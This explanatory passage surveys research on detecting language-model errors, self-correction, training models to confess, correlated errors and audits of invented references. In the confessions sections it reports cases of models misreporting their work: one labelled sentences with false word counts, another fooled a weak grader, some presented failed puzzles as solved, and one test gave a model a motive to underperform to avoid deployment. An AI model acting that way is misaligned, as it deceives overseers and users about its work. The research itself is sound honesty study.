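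### Errors that repeat

As the last row of the table shows, semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, just as it is for "Paris", so it can't detect these errors. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It matters more when more of a model's errors repeat. Most of GPT-5 mini's errors in the Washington State University study did, so semantic entropy would have missed them.

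Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect directly. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. On errors that varied, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and question set. On self-consistent errors it had 0.36 to 0.54, which is no better than guessing. (It can fall below 0.5 because the repeated errors look perfectly consistent while some right answers come out in more than one version.)

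Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that pattern holds, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect, since it can push a model towards giving the same answer every time.

A related problem arises when a system uses entropy to decide which questions to answer. Suppose 50 of 100 answers have zero entropy and 10 of those 50 are wrong. No cut-off can then bring the error rate below 20%, because all 50 have the same entropy and a cut-off can't separate them. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such a limit when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions. Entropy methods couldn't get the error rate below 15% unless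 the system declined to answer nearly all the questions.

Sampling is also slow because the model has to answer each question many times. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high entropy doesn't reveal the cause. The model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and fail to use it.

### Varying the weights

Repeated sampling changes the random draw but keeps the model's weights fixed. One could instead change the weights slightly and measure how much the output changes. If many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different outputs, the training data don't determine the output.

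In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, a preprint from October, Edeling and Coveney (2026) estimate the uncertainty of a network's outputs, mainly for networks that predict numbers. Exploring every combination of a million weights is impossible, so they look for a few combined changes to the weights that most affect how well the network fits the data. They make random changes of those kinds, run the network with each, and use the spread of the outputs as an error bar.

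For a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, three such directions were enough for the 90% error bars to contain 90% of held-out measurements. Under the standard Bayesian formula, in which uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, error bars from 50 directions contained only about 60%. But Edeling and Coveney arrived at three by adding directions until the error bars contained 90% of those same measurements. The result is therefore good evidence that a few directions can be enough, but weaker evidence that the error bars would be as accurate on new data.

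They also tried a small network that writes molecules as strings of characters. With three directions, the share of chemically valid strings fell from 87% to 44%. This drop measures the network's sensitivity but doesn't show whether the method finds its mistakes. Edeling and Coveney leave large language models to future work, and Highfield stresses that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. Even if the method scales, it may not help with popular misconceptions, because falsehoods repeated in training text constrain the weights as firmly as repeated truths.

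### How a correctness probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, in this case to predict whether an answer is right. They ask the model several hundred or several thousand questions with known answers and mark each reply right or wrong. For each reply they save the internal state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B that state is a list of 3,584 numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

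*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of numbers, and training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The researchers then test the probe on questions it hasn't seen. A stricter test uses questions from another subject, because a probe might pass the first test by learning, for example, that this model often answers sports questions wrongly.

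Tan and colleagues trained probes on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. They tested each probe on the kind of question it was trained on and on the other kind. The table shows their published AUROCs, averaged over the models and question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Model grades its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
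| Probe, same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe plus a second model's states, same set | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's states, other set | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Probes caught many of the repeated errors that sampling missed. They were worse at detecting these than errors that varied from answer to answer, and the gap widened when the questions came from the other set.

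The last two rows come from a second probe, trained on the states of a different model as it reads the first model's answer. Different models rarely make the same mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

In detecting repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on the model's own internal states scored 0.825. A probe on a smaller, 3-billion-weight model that read the same questions and answers scored 0.81. Since the second probe did nearly as well, the first may mostly be detecting something about the question, such as how hard it is, or about how well the answer fits it. Most of what it detects is probably not information found only in Qwen's own states.

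Phillips and colleagues found that the better method depends on the model. On trivia, semantic entropy detected errors better than a probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), but the probe did better for Qwen3-4B (0.89 against 0.84) because many of Qwen's wrong answers had almost no entropy. The two scores correlated only moderately, and combining them usually worked better than using entropy alone. The main exception was the hardest question set, which was medical, where adding a probe did not reliably help the system meet its target error rate. The experiments tested short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion weights, so the results may not apply to essays or frontier models.

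### Correctness or self-judgement

A probe with a good AUROC may still be reading something other than correctness. If a researcher asks a model whether its own answer is right, the reply agrees with the answer key more often than not. A probe trained on "right" and "wrong" could therefore learn to predict the model's own judgement instead, and an ordinary test would hardly show the difference. Take 100 answers that divide like this:

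| | Model judges it right | Model judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 60 | 5 |
| Actually wrong | 15 | 20 |

A probe that detected only the model's judgement would have an AUROC of 0.75 for correctness. It would miss all 15 wrong answers that the model judges to be right, which are the errors a user most needs to catch.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from self-judgement by looking only at the cases where they conflict, which in this example are 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones. A probe should score the 5 right answers higher if it reads correctness, and the 15 wrong answers higher if it reads self-judgement.

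Lu sampled eight answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems and questions about film actors, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each question that produced both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the model answered yes or no to both with a probability of at least 70%. Lu took the internal states from the end of each answer, before the follow-up question appeared.

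The simplest probe in the study is the average internal state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Lu fitted it on mathematics and tested it on films, then the other way round, without giving it any information about the model's judgements. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that it had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87.

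Lu then used all four cells of the table to estimate one direction for self-judgement and another for correctness. On the conflict cases in the other subject, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, so it tended to score wrong answers above correct ones. Both results also held on MMLU and TruthfulQA, and after correcting for the answer's length and probability. Even on new questions from the same subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases.

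The AUROC of 0.17 may arise because the "correctness" direction still contains some of the model's judgement of its own answers, and so fails when that judgement conflicts with the truth. This would happen if, among the answers it endorses, the model endorses the right ones more strongly. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model represents truth backwards.

The study's design limits how far it undermines other probes. Lu selected questions that the model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and on which it gave confident verdicts, so the conflict cases may be rare in normal use. The probes were simple differences of averages, and a more flexible classifier might find a correctness signal that they miss. Tan and colleagues' probes beat the models' own grading on repeated errors, by 0.81 to 0.66, but their right and wrong answers came from different questions,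 so a probe could gain by detecting hard questions. Lu removed that clue by comparing right and wrong answers to the same questions. The two sets of results are compatible if probes mostly detect a mixture of the question's difficulty and the model's assessment of its own answer.

### A signal at the end of the answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows where in the model such a judgement is located and what it does. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer again and asked whether it was correct, Y or N. A line break, which the model also processes as a token, separates the answer from the instruction to check it. At that token, the model has read the question and the answer, but not the instruction.

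A probe of the model's internal state at the line break predicted the coming verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best prediction from other signals, which combined stated confidence, token probabilities and whether the answer was right, reached 0.908. The gap was much larger among wrong answers alone, at 0.958 against 0.715. The internal state effectively contained an assessment of the answer before the model was asked for one, and the model's stated confidence conveyed only part of that assessment.

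Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this signal. They replaced the answer in the checking prompt with an average over other answers, which left the model nothing specific to check. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, which is zero at chance, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. When they restored the original state only at the line break in one middle layer, d′ recovered to 0.89. Restoring the state at two later positions had no effect, although a probe could detect the verdict there too, so the model doesn't always use information that a probe can find.

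Removing only the state at the line break, however, did no harm. The signal there is enough to support error detection, but the last token of the answer seems to carry the same information, since removing both did more damage at some layers than removing that token alone.

These AUROCs are easy to misread. They measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, and the verdict was often wrong. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It got about 25 of every 100 questions wrong, and its verdicts would flag about 8 of those 25, plus one or two right answers. A user who discarded everything flagged would still find errors in about 18% of the rest. For predicting whether an answer was right, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and token probabilities 0.76, while the yes-or-no verdict by itself works out at about 0.65. The researchers describe the internal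 signal as holding more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does, but most of what they measured was information about its opinion. (The state also gave a weak indication, with an AUROC of 0.61, of which wrong answers the model could put right.)

### Whether the signal carries over to new subjects

Models contain information about their errors that doesn't appear in their answers, at least in the small open models that researchers can inspect. One form is disagreement between samples, which a reader who sees only one answer can't detect. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes another form, from a 2023 study by Slobodkin and colleagues, which found signs in the internal states that a question had no answer, even when the model invented one.

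Transfer to new subjects is less certain. Semantic entropy has an advantage here because it needs no training. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe for comparison, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. Tan and colleagues' probes lost only 0.02 on varying errors but 0.06 on repeated ones. Their probes used the best-performing layer at the end of the answer, while Farquhar and colleagues used the final layer, which may explain some of the difference. Trivia and school science are also fairly similar subjects. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on a wider range of subjects, and it transferred to some much better than to others.

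*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 sets of questions and tasks, including summaries, code and tool use. How well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model. Access to the model's internal states raised the best achievable performance, but did not reliably improve detection.

Lu's result is another reason for caution, even when a probe transfers, because the part that transferred best was the model's judgement of its own answers. If that is generally true, a low score on an unfamiliar subject is still a useful warning, since models reject few of their right answers (2% in Gemma's case). A high score is much less informative, because it may only show that the model accepts its own wrong answer. Researchers who want to rely on a probe in their own field would first have to test it on answers from that field that they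 have marked themselves, and include enough of the wrong answers that the model accepts.

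## Experiments on self-correction and admitting failure

A model with some internal sign that its answer is wrong could use it to fix the answer or warn the user. But finding an error, fixing it and telling the user are separate abilities. A model asked for a stranger's birthday might detect that its answer is a guess but have no better one. It might also detect a problem and not mention it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that was asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts would be hard. It then wrote sentences of other lengths, labelled them "(12)" and "(18)", and disclosed the mismatch only in a separate report that the researchers requested.

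### Revising without outside help

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the improvement to the design of the experiments. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions, review their own answers for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

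| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds without help | With revision stopped once the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column repeats the earlier design, in which the experimenters compared each answer with the key and stopped the revision as soon as it was right. The model could therefore correct wrong answers but could not spoil right ones. Guessing also does well under this rule. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with an untried option would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in all. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, less than two points below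 GPT-3.5's score.

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row. The biggest drop was GPT-3.5's on common sense, where many wrong options look relevant and asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, dropped from 62% to 36.5% on school mathematics. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request with Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, and accuracy fell with all of them.

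Some earlier gains also came from unfair comparisons. In one method, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's solutions, which raised accuracy on school mathematics from 76.7% to 83.0% but used nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%. In a writing task, the review prompt contained a fuller explanation of the requirements than the original prompt did. Once Huang and colleagues moved that explanation into the original prompt, first drafts scored 81.8% and revised drafts 75.1%.

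### Counting repairs and damage

All these results are net changes in accuracy, which combine two opposite effects. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, write the change as

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *d*

where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *d* is the share of right answers that it spoils. The more accurate a model is, the less damage it can afford. GPT-4 began with 95.5% of its school mathematics right. Even if revision had repaired half of its errors, spoiling 2.4% of the right answers would have cancelled the gain.

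Net accuracy can also hide how much has changed. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, get 80 right and then revise.

| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after revision | Accuracy if someone rejects the bad changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 12 | 12 | 80% | 92% |
| Model C | 2 | 0 | 82% | 82% |

Model C has the best net accuracy, and the other two are equal. But Model B corrected 12 of the 20 answers it had gotten wrong. A programmer who can test both versions of a piece of code would get the most from Model B, while a user who can't check would lose 15% of its originally correct answers.

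Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, judge its answers, and then answer each question again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The published test statistic implies that about 310 of the 7,227 answers changed from wrong to right and about 43 from right to wrong.

In the same experiment, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and only 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. In both groups, a changed answer was right only about 28% to 40% of the time. Finding the error made Gemma much more likely to try again, but had little effect on whether the new answer was right. Reasoning problems may be different, because the hard part there seems to be finding the error. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gladys Tyen and others, who found that models could correct errors in reasoning if someone told them where the error was.

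### When better formatting looks like self-correction

Chen and colleagues found that even the counts of repaired and spoiled answers can be wrong. A benchmark's grading program extracts a final answer from the model's text, usually by looking for a marker or an option letter. If the model runs out of space before it states an answer, the program marks the question wrong. If this happens on 20 of 100 questions, and the model then answers all 20 on a second turn and gets 14 right, accuracy rises by 14 points, though the model may not have revised any answers.

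The researchers tested four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights and Google's Gemma 4 12B on mathematics, trivia, programming and multiple-choice questions. The largest apparent gain came from Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, where revision raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. But the scoring program could not read about 20% of the first answers. Among questions where it could read both the first and revised answers, the gain was less than one point.

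This comparison doesn't prove that the other gains came from formatting, because the model might have corrected some of its unreadable answers. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a control. They kept the text of each first and revised reply, added "Final answer (a single letter):" at the end, and allowed the model to produce nothing except a valid option letter. With every answer readable, the gain from revision shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining 5.3 points could be genuine corrections, or the extra request could itself have changed some answers. Across the six combinations of model and test with at least 8% unreadable first answers, the control closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain and the gain on readable answers. (The paper counts eight such combinations, but only six of its published rows meet the threshold, and those six give the 71%.)

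Formatting can also make revision look harmful. Revision lowered Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on MMLU by 5.3 points when the prompts often made replies run too long, but raised it by 8 points when the prompts were clearer and replies had more space. If a model's first answer is right and its second is unreadable, the scoring treats revision as having made the answer wrong, which makes older results harder to interpret. Formatting may have caused some of the drops that Huang and colleagues reported, but nobody can rerun their GPT-3.5 experiment because OpenAI withdrew that version of the model in September 2024.

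Leaving formatting aside, the effect of revision depended on the model's size. The two smallest models changed between 5% and 20% of their readable answers, and in five of six tests the changes did more harm than good. The models with 4 billion weights or more rarely changed a readable answer, except in trivia and programming. On trivia, revision raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 3 points and the 9B model's by 0.7, which fits the result for Gemma 3. Revising only the lowest-confidence answers could not have helped these larger models much, since even a perfect choice of which answers to revise would have added at most about 3.6 points.

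Chen and colleagues also tried two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision produced no net gain on readable answers in any of the five tests, although it seemed to add 8 to 27.5 points. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because up to 49% of the first answers were unreadable and the team lost access to Hy3 before finishing.

### What reasoning models changed

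Chen and colleagues tested the Qwen3.5 models with their "thinking" mode switched off. Reasoning models can check and revise their work before they answer, so their first answer may already be corrected. Asking a reasoning model to review its finished answer therefore tests only whether it can find errors that its earlier checks missed.

Reinforcement learning also gives the model outside feedback during training. If a program can verify the final answer, the model earns the full reward for a correct one even if it made a mistake and fixed it along the way, so it can learn to catch its mistakes. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' conclusion, because the models they tested had no outside feedback while revising. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the signal they found at the end of Gemma's answers may also make reasoning models go back and try again, but they didn't test a reasoning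 model.

Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't guarantee that it will learn to check its work, and gives it no reason to report failure. Feng and colleagues found that small models trained on number-grid puzzles rarely checked their solutions or reported failure until the researchers added examples of checking to the training material. Checking also has limits in much stronger systems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled few of the conjectures it had picked, even with copies of itself as reviewers.

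### Training models to confess

OpenAI tried rewarding honesty separately from the main answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone. The score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so if the model cheated on a task, admitting it doesn't reduce that reward.

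*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty can be the easiest way to score well on a confession, even if the grader doesn't know what really happened. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick is then more likely to succeed. In the confession, however, the model can simply point to the trick, which is easy to verify. If the grader accepts such an admission more than half the time, the model scores better by admitting the trick than by telling a lie with a 50% chance of success.

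An experiment with the word-counting task supports this. OpenAI used a weak grader that was bad at counting to grade both the letters and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with false labels, so its true performance on the letters got worse. But its confessions became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly all the failures.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke cheating, scheming, hallucination and broken instructions. On average, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke the rules half the time and 22% if it broke them a fifth of the time.

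Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state outright that it had failed an objective, where before it had often said it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, giving it a reason to do badly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain why, and the grader counted many of these borderline cases as failures to confess.

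Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors the model hadn't noticed. This limits what confessions can do about false answers, because even a perfectly honest model can report only the errors it has noticed. Gemma, for example, recognised fewer than a third of its wrong trivia answers. A confession's list of uncertainties might cover some of the unrecognised errors, though Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer the researchers' questions honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

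### The same training can produce different habits

The 4.4% comes from one version of one model, and repeating the training might give a different rate. Feng and colleagues, at Stanford and Anthropic, measured this kind of variation for models whose training didn't reward admitting failure. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 46 from 3, 7, 8 and 25 with (25 − 7) × 3 − 8. A program can check any solution, so there is no doubt about whether the model failed.

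The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples of admitting failure. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated this stage 20 times with different random choices. They measured disclosure as the share of responses admitting failure among those the model finished but failed.

| | Lowest of 20 runs | Highest of 20 runs |
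|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 34% | 49% |
| Failures admitted | 26% | 90% |
| Failures presented as successes | 9% | 28% |

These 20 models solved fairly similar numbers of problems. Training didn't consistently make them less likely to admit failure, since half of the runs ended with more admissions than the starting model and half with fewer. The test problems were ones that the starting model had failed and admitted failing, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but they can be compared fairly between runs.

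Tiny differences were enough to change the result. In one test, Feng and colleagues altered only how the computer divided each batch of training data. The calculation was mathematically the same, but the rounding errors differed. Disclosure ranged from 19% to 85% across six such settings. In another, they copied a half-trained model and continued the training ten times, and the copies ended with disclosure rates of 11% to 88%. (This was the widest spread in eight tests of that kind.)

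Finding an error and reporting it were also separate steps here. The models admitted failure more consistently when the researchers inserted the blank line that came before failure reports in the training examples, but not when they inserted a message that the previous attempt was wrong. The models seem to have learned when to report failure partly from the layout of the text.

The same instability appeared in a behavior unrelated to confessing failure. The researchers taught the model to open some replies with "Thanks for the question." without giving it a rule for when to do so. After reinforcement learning, some runs never used the phrase and others used it 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. This suggests that rewarding confessions directly in training would give more consistent results than ignoring them,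 though it doesn't establish how consistent OpenAI's method is.

Feng and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, penalising the model for drifting from its starting point whenever it failed a problem. In 19 pairs of runs with a 7-billion-weight model, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 28 points to 9, and failures presented as successes fell from 27% to 14%. The 7B model also solved slightly more problems, but the smaller model solved fewer. Some of the effect may come from slower learning in general. In smaller experiments, models from the Gemma and Phi families didn't vary as widely, so the problem is not universal. Tests on puzzles like Countdown can't show how common it is in commercial chatbots.

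### When a second model helps

A second model can catch errors that the first one can't find, provided it doesn't make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

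Choosing a model from another company helped only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, as more accurate models tended to share more of their errors even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it gave less accurate models too much credit by approving the errors it shared with them. It also penalized more accurate models for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

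Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Pairs drawn from 38 models still shared more errors than chance would predict. The researchers measured how different two models were by compressing their replies to unrelated prompts, since texts with common patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Dissimilar models therefore make better checkers, but their errors are not independent.

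Voting among many models has the same weakness. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 real models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the study concludes that the group "knows" the answer. That is too generous, because if each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

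*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

A second model catches fewer of the first model's errors when the two tend to fail on the same questions, but it still helps. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 questions, and comparing their answers will expose 17.6 of the first model's 20 errors. If both are wrong on 12 questions, the comparison will expose 12.8 errors, or 64%. The comparison will also flag some of the first model's right answers, 16 in the first case and 8 in the second, so someone has to work out which answer, if either, is correct.

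These catch rates may be lower than they would be on open questions, because multiple-choice tests limit wrong answers to a few options. On open questions, Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between two models' repeated errors, though they counted an error as shared only if both models gave it every time. The best checker is probably a different kind of model that is at least as accurate as the first. It is still unlikely to catch a popular misconception that both models learned from their training text, unless it can consult a source or run a test.

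## Audits of AI answers and AI-assisted science

Audits check the answers that AI products gave users, or the work that scientists published with the help of AI. They come closer to the errors people meet in practice than benchmarks and experiments do, which test models under conditions that researchers choose. But auditors still decide what to check and what counts as an error.

### Search summaries and news answers

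The New York Times and Oumi, an AI start-up, tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches. The summaries were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2.5 and 91% of the time after Google switched to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, and Google objected that they don't resemble what people search for. The 9% error rate therefore may not apply to ordinary searches, but the two results can still be compared because the questions were the same. About 3% of SimpleQA's answer key is wrong, so up to a third of Gemini 3's apparent errors could be mistakes in the key.

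In the European Broadcasting Union's study, journalists graded around 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. This rate is higher than the 9% to 15% for AI Overviews mainly because the journalists also counted missing or misleading sources, lack of context and opinion presented as fact. Sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers. Major inaccuracies, the only category comparable to the AI Overviews figures, affected 20%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions, because an answer about the news may need several sentences on events that are still changing, while a SimpleQA question has one short, settled answer.

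### Invented references

References are the easiest part of a scientific text to audit, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Audits should count invented references separately from inaccurate ones, which name a real work but get a detail such as the author or year wrong.

In a 2025 experiment, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders and checked all 176 references. GPT-4o had invented 35 (20%) of them. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45%) contained errors, most often in the DOI, the permanent identifier that leads to a paper online. In total, 56% of the references were either invented or contained errors. The invented ones are worse, because they support nothing, while a reader can usually still find a real paper whose DOI is wrong. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references on depression and 28% to 29% of those on binge eating disorder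 and body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have written much less about. This fits the theory that models err most on facts that are rare in their training text.

Newer models still invent references, at least when researchers simply ask them for sources. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) mentions a September preprint in which 26 language models invented 55% of the medical references they supplied.

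Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that 146,932 invented references entered four collections of papers in 2025. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 onwards. The papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), the Social Science Research Network (SSRN) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

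A program extracted the title of each cited work and searched for it in two large databases, finding matches for 95.1% of the references. A small OpenAI model then removed items that were probably not academic works, cutting the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. A second attempt at extracting the titles cut it to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

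Many of the references that still had no match were real but had been missed because, for example, the databases didn't cover them or the program had misread the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to classify each one. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they took that level as their method's ordinary error rate and attributed only the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

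Subtracting a baseline removes false positives that were as common in 2021 as in 2025, but it can't remove new ones. For example, the databases may not yet have indexed some very recent works, which only recent papers can cite. The Google Scholar search should have caught most of these. The excess was also larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, as one would expect if models were responsible. The method also produces false negatives, because it checks only titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes a reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, which a title search would accept.

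The figure of 146,932 is less exact than it looks. The data end in August 2025, when the estimate was about 12,700 a month, and Zhao and colleagues assumed the trend continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the monthly figure comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample and scaled up the result.

Other audits have found far fewer. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published two counts in 2026, one of biomedical papers in The Lancet in May and one of papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in October. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the Lancet count with the estimate by Zhao and colleagues.

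| Audit | References checked | Invented references | Share of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million | 146,932 (estimate for 2025) | 0.21% to 1.91% in August 2025 |
| Columbia, Lancet | 97.1 million | 4,046 in 2,810 papers | 0.004% |
| Columbia, PNAS | 21.6 million | 1,135 in 619 papers | 0.005% |

The Columbia team put the rate of invented references in biomedical papers at one in 24,000, while Zhao and colleagues put it at one in 370. Part of the gap is because the Columbia figure averages over several years and the other is for a single late month. Most of it is probably because the Columbia team checked only references that carried an identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the team could find an invented reference only if the model had attached a false identifier or one belonging to another paper. The Columbia figures are therefore best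 treated as a minimum.

Automatic flags also vary greatly in quality. Two experts reviewed 400 of the references flagged in the PNAS audit and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a conservative manual check confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates. Counting every flagged reference as fabricated would have been roughly right for the PNAS audit, but could have given a figure 15 times too high for *Testing Our Foundations*.

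Most affected papers contain one or two invented references among many real ones. But in the PNAS audit, 27 of the 619 papers had five or more, and these contained over a third of the invented references. Specialists in language models also publish invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three leading conferences on language processing, half of which were from the most recent meeting.

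Most invented references survive to publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which isn't designed to check references. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that the papers in the Lancet count include 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which can influence how doctors treat patients. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the flagged papers, and never because of the references.

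These rates are still much lower than the 20% or 55% that models produce when asked for references, partly because most references don't come from a model and many authors check the ones that do. If models invent 20% of the references they suggest, a rate of 0.39% on arXiv would mean that about 2% of all references there came from a model and went in unchecked. A low rate in the literature therefore doesn't show that the models are reliable. The rate also excludes real papers cited for claims they don't support, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common and much harder to detect.

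### Whole pieces of research

A paper with perfect references can still reach a false conclusion. To find out how often this happens, researchers have had AI systems carry out entire studies and asked experts to grade the results.

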